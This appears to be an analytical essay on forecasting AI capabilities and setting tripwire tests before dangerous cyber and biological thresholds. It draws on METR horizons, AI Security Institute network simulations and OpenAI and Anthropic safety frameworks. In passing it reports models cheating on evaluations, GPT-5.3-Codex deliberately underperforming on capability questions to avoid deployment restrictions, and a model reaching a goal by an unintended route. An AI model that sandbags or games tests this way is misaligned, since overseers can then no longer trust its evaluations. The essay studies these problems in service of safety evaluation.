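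METR's trend is hard to check for a different reason: its estimates can be very uncertain. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about two hours. Doubling every 196 days would have raised that to nearly six hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and doubling every 89 days would have raised it to about 20. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval includes both forecasts, so we can't tell from this result which rate was right.

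In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with company data. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points. Naam puts the length of tasks on which AI succeeds 80% of the time at 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes inside Google. He finds that the 80% horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

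Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. A constant gap would move forecast dates later without changing the growth rate, and at one doubling every 89 days, even a factor of 33 is a delay of about 15 months. Naam's more serious objection is that OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

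### An unstable scale or a list of verdicts

Cheating can make a horizon even less certain. METR looks for runs in which a model got credit without doing the intended work, and reviewers may change those runs' scores. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and considered none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which equals more than 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

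A pass-fail test would have the same problem. If the pass mark were success on half of all 24-hour tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol would fail on the lowest estimate and pass on the other two, so the testers would still have to decide how to score cheating. A record of only "pass" or "fail" would not show how much the result depended on that decision.

An unstable scale is therefore still better for forecasting than a list of pass-fail verdicts, if forecasters use it to estimate the direction and rough speed of progress and not to predict a date. A developer that wants warning of abilities its models don't yet have may have little other evidence. The airline has a better option for its rebooking task. It can keep running the same test and extrapolate the success rate, without assuming that its task behaves like METR's.

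Both approaches depend on keeping the detailed results. Fithian could relax METR's assumptions by going back to the results for individual tasks, which would have been impossible with only verdicts. Such results may be impossible to recover later. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

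## Can pass-fail tests warn before a dangerous capability threshold is crossed?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might set one at the ability to carry out, without human help, a cyberattack that would take an expert 40 hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes thresholds as conditions for going ahead with a risky activity. The developer may proceed if its model is below the threshold or if adequate safety measures are in place. The paper calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but easier to evaluate than risk itself. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that developers leave terms such as "large-scale catastrophe" undefined. Even a well-defined threshold raises a problem of timing.

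The developer could give every new model a 40-hour attack to carry out on a practice network. Unlike in the airline's tests, passing is bad news, because it shows that the model has the dangerous capability. As long as models fail, the developer can release them with ordinary safeguards. But the first model to pass has already reached the threshold, and the earlier failures don't show that a pass is coming. If the stronger safeguards take six months to build, the developer has to withhold the model for six months or accept the risk of releasing it without them.

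### Tripwire tests and lead time

Developers can get a warning from a tripwire test, an easier test that models should pass before they reach the threshold. A ten-hour attack could be a tripwire for the 40-hour one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) instead uses "tripwire" to mean the dangerous capability itself. In an earlier primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Karnofsky describes leaving a "buffer" by adding safeguards when tests suggest that this capability is near.

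Suppose the length of attack that models can carry out doubles every four months, which is close to some recent estimates for software tasks. Going from 10 hours to 40 takes two doublings, or eight months. If the developer runs the tripwire test every three months, a model may reach the 10-hour level just after a test, so the warning may come only five months before models reach the 40-hour level.

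The elicitation gap shortens the warning further. This is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training. If a model manages 10-hour attacks in the developer's test but could manage 20-hour ones for an attacker with better tools, the model is only one doubling from the threshold. That leaves four months of warning, or one month at worst after allowing for the time between tests.

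In general, suppose capability doubles every d months and the tripwire is at a fraction f of the threshold. If the developer tests every i months and better elicitation multiplies capability by g, the shortest lead time is

d · log₂(1/f) − i − d · log₂(g).

| Lead time from a tripwire at a quarter of the threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| With continuous testing and no elicitation gap | 8 months | 14 months |
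| With a test every 3 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| With a test every 3 months and a twofold elicitation gap | 1 month | 4 months |

Neither final figure leaves enough time to build safeguards that take six months. At the faster doubling rate, the developer would need a tripwire at about a tenth of the threshold, which in the example is an attack of about four hours. At the slower rate, the tripwire would need to be at about a fifth of the threshold, or about eight hours.

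The doubling time can also change after the developer has chosen a tripwire. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time for cyber tasks of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months three months later. The next two models it reported on exceeded the faster trend. A developer with a tripwire at a quarter of the threshold, a test every three months and a twofold elicitation gap would have expected five months' warning on the first estimate and less than two on the second.

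These calculations assume that capability grows smoothly, but developers release models one at a time. A new model with four times the capability of the last could pass the tripwire test and reach the threshold on the same day. Testing during training helps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers set safety buffers either in months or in "effective compute", a measure of the resources that go into training. They then look for test results that indicate a model is one buffer away from the threshold.

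### Spacing the tests

To put a tripwire at a quarter of the threshold, a developer needs a scale on which "a quarter" is meaningful. The time people take to complete a task is one such scale, though it is imperfect. Without a scale like this, the developer can still order tests by difficulty, for example from a beginner's exercise to a professional one to an attack on a whole network.

This ladder of tests is an ordinal scale, because it ranks models without showing how far apart they are. Geologists use another ordinal scale, the Mohs scale, to rank minerals by which can scratch which. Diamond is 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8, but the difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is much larger than the difference between corundum and topaz. Likewise, a developer whose model has just reached the second-highest step can't tell from the tests whether the highest is three months or thirty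 months away.

Several proposals for early warning depend on such an ordered series of tests. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) suggests using "precursory capabilities" to make existing thresholds easier to apply. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a "significant buffer" between the capabilities a project must report and those that would make it pause. The order of the tests is enough to put reporting before pausing, but deciding whether the buffer is significant requires some idea of how far apart the two sets of capabilities are.

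A more capable model may fail a test that a weaker one passed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes 15 simulated networks on which the company tested its models' hacking ability. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12, more than any earlier model, but failed one that a weaker model had solved. OpenAI had since removed an unintended weakness from that network, which may explain the result. GPT-5.2-Codex had also failed two networks that the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved. If a developer had relied on either of those two networks alone for warning, the newer model would have seemed further from the threshold than the older one.

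### When a failure is misleading

A tripwire test can miss a dangerous capability by chance. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at an attack, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The developer would need 29 attempts to reduce that chance below 5%. An attacker doesn't need a reliable model, because 20 attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

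In OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, a model passes if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so one with a 10% success rate has about an 81% chance of passing. This rule would be far too lenient for a refund assistant, which could pass despite making wrong promises in 15 of the 16 attempts. When the test is for a dangerous capability, a lenient rule is more cautious because it flags models that succeed only occasionally.

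More attempts don't help if the testers use the model badly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats each round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI says it evaluates models with the best available supporting software and uses versions that rarely refuse. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also counts refusals as successes, because a model that refuses may still know the answer. On one set of questions about practical obstacles to making biological weapons, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, which explains an apparent dip in its score.

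The result of a pass-fail test also depends on how persistent the tester is. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, the model often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions. Irregular told it to carry on, but a tester who had accepted the first answer would have recorded more failures.

Some models can recognise a test and may deliberately do worse on it. Apollo Research also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and found that it sometimes underperformed on questions about its capabilities in subjects like biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Repeating the same test may not reveal this behaviour, because the failures are not random and independent. OpenAI says it will respond by using elicitation methods that overcome the problem, or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what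 the model could have scored.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's models in spring 2026 show what a more detailed record can add to a list of passes and fails. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

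According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first model to complete the attack was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Before April, a record of whether models completed the attack would have shown only failures. Opus 4.6, released in February, would have looked no closer to success than GPT-4o, released in 2024. Opus 4.6's ten failed attempts were also weak evidence that it couldn't complete the attack, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

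The step count was more informative. If every step had the same chance of success and each attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step and a 22% chance of completing all 32. On these assumptions, ten failures in a row would happen about 9% of the time, and testers who saw the average could have suspected that complete attacks were close. The same calculation gives Mythos Preview a 46% chance of completing the attack, which is compatible with three successes in ten.

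Real steps are not equally hard, so this calculation could easily mislead. If every attempt by Opus 4.6 had stopped at the same obstacle around step 16, testers could have learned little from the average about when a model would get past it. Testers also need to know how many attempts were completed. A model that finished half its attempts and failed at the first step in the others would also average about 16, but it would be much more dangerous. The step count could therefore have given testers about two months' warning that a complete attack was plausible, but they could not have used it to predict the date of one.

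In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the rise from three to six was chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of ten.

The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed it. The simulated network includes systems that control industrial equipment, but the institute had noted in April that the model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so its failure didn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial ones. The verdict "fail" left out where the model got stuck, which was the most useful part of the result, and could have falsely reassured someone worried about attacks on industry. A developer that tested only when it released a model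 with a new name would also have missed the improvement.

Completing either attack does not prove that a model could break into a well-run company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. For a threshold that concerns well-defended targets, completing a full simulated attack therefore serves as a tripwire.

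Choices that make results comparable over time can make them less useful as a warning. In its shorter cyber tests, the institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Models did better with more tokens on the simulated networks, and were still improving at 100 million. The institute keeps the limit because models succeed so often without it that the institute can't calculate a trend. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and always solved the sixth once the limit was removed. A developer checking whether a model has reached a threshold should therefore use the larger budget, even though tracking progress requires the smaller one.

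Detailed results can also give warning about other developers' models. The AI Security Institute found that one open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, performed like Opus 4.6 on the shorter tasks and like the older Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. That put it four to seven months behind the best models. If that gap lasts, governments will have roughly that long after a new ability appears in the best closed models to prepare for people using it without the developer's safeguards. A pass-fail list that open-weight models and Opus 4.6 had both failed would not have shown the size of the gap.

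### OpenAI's cybersecurity levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

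The framework combines pass marks with judgement. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results alongside other evidence, and can ask for more expensive investigations by experts. The company also starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

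| Model | OpenAI's judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Below High | Ruled out |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Ruled out |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) | Treated as High | Precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra (7 August 2026) | Possibly Critical | Not ruled out |
| GPT-6 Astra (1 September 2026) | Critical | Demonstrated attacks and other tests |

In November, OpenAI expected models to cross the High threshold soon because capabilities were rising quickly. This gave about three months of useful warning, based on the trend as well as a pass-fail verdict. OpenAI then judged GPT-5.2-Codex very capable but still below the High threshold.

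OpenAI used three tests to assess GPT-5.3-Codex against its High capability level: professional hacking puzzles, a benchmark of web application flaws called CVE-Bench, and the simulated networks. The pass marks, which OpenAI calls "canary thresholds", serve as tripwires. A model that fails any of the tests is below High, but passing all three does not show that a model has reached it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Irregular also gave it a harder set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of them.

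The published scores don't show clearly what had changed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of the simulated networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the two models did equally well on the puzzles. OpenAI says GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the necessary consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. On that benchmark the newer model scored 90% and the older one 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the difference is about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI doesn't give the pass mark and also considers other evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether those three attempts mattered.

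The company called its decision precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported. The difference hardly affects users, because OpenAI applied the High safeguards either way, but it limits what forecasters can infer from the dates. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical about seven months after it first treated a model as High. Because nobody knows when a model actually reached High, those seven months don't measure how fast capability grew between the two levels.

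OpenAI had little warning that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes results from "the past few days" and says the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. Its decision in February had given it six months to prepare, and it had strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse with each release since then. But it still had to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it improved those safeguards further.

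OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final judgement. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

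Astra's exploits in a browser and an operating system are examples of the dangerous behaviour itself, so they are much stronger evidence than a pass on an easier test. But the definition requires exploits in "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to infer that Astra could do the same elsewhere. That inference is plausible, but it is a claim about general capability that goes beyond the attacks the experts saw.

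### Anthropic's chemical and biological levels

Anthropic went through a similar change for chemical and biological weapons. It ties its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards. One threshold, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The review gives Anthropic 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers, because most have no quantities attached.

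A developer can't test this threshold directly, because that would mean letting people try to build a weapon. Karnofsky's primer describes substitutes, from the most realistic and expensive to the least. Volunteers could attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help. Testers could ask the model questions that arose when human experts advised such volunteers. The cheapest and most common approach is to ask the model about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons.

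Anthropic had time to prepare its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because it started before it thought any of its models needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require them, but that the company expected later models to be increasingly likely to reach the threshold. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that the model was below the threshold.

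By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so those tests no longer helped it determine whether the models had definitely crossed the threshold. When it rewrote its safety policy that month, the company described this as a "zone of ambiguity". It had found capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected, which it blamed partly on the immature science of evaluation. It could add safeguards in response, but it conceded that its uncertainty made a weak case for persuading others in the industry to act.

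The same difficulty appeared with a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added a caveat about its confidence in that conclusion. In both areas, the company still had to make a yes-or-no decision after its pass-fail tests stopped giving clear results.

### Whether cautious tripwires are enough

An engineer could accept all this and still see no need to measure capability, because the developer can choose an easy test that any sufficiently dangerous model would pass. Until a model passes, the developer knows the danger is absent, and once one does, the developer adds safeguards without asking how dangerous the model is. Karnofsky supports part of this reasoning when he says that poor results on a test of a prerequisite for a dangerous capability are evidence that a model lacks that capability. People who disagree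 about how soon AI will become dangerous can also agree on such a rule, since those who expect no danger expect to do little more than run the tests.

The reasoning worked for Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in February 2026, when both companies applied stronger safeguards without establishing exactly what their models could do. If the aim is only to avoid releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a pass-fail test with a cautious threshold is better than an uncertain capability estimate that the developer interprets optimistically.

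Testing for a prerequisite skill gives warning only if a model can't reach the dangerous capability without that skill. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to get a password by exploiting a fault in the encryption. It instead found the password in data being sent to a logging service. A developer that treated breaking the encryption as a prerequisite could have cleared a model that couldn't break it but could still get in through the logs. GPT-5.3-Codex found the intended fault after OpenAI closed the other route, so it had both abilities, but a different model might have only one.

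A tripwire also gives only one warning. After a model passes, later models will normally pass too, and the test can't distinguish a model just above the tripwire from one just below the threshold. Karnofsky therefore recommends designing "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that a developer could run within about a year. In one such test, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If the model succeeded, he thinks the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability. A limit eval is a useful last check, but it is so close to the threshold that the original timing problem returns. The developer can get more warnings by adding tests between the tripwire and the limit eval.

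The burden of acting early matters most. Karnofsky says that if safeguards are quick and cheap, a developer can add them as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible, without a formal commitment. Tripwires are for risks that call for difficult or expensive measures, which are also the measures that make a very cautious tripwire hardest to keep to. For a Critical model, OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If capability doubled every four months, a tripwire at a tenth of the threshold could trigger such a halt about 13 months early. A developer under commercial pressure would soon argue that the danger was still far off, and its critics would have little evidence to answer with if the record contained only passes and fails.
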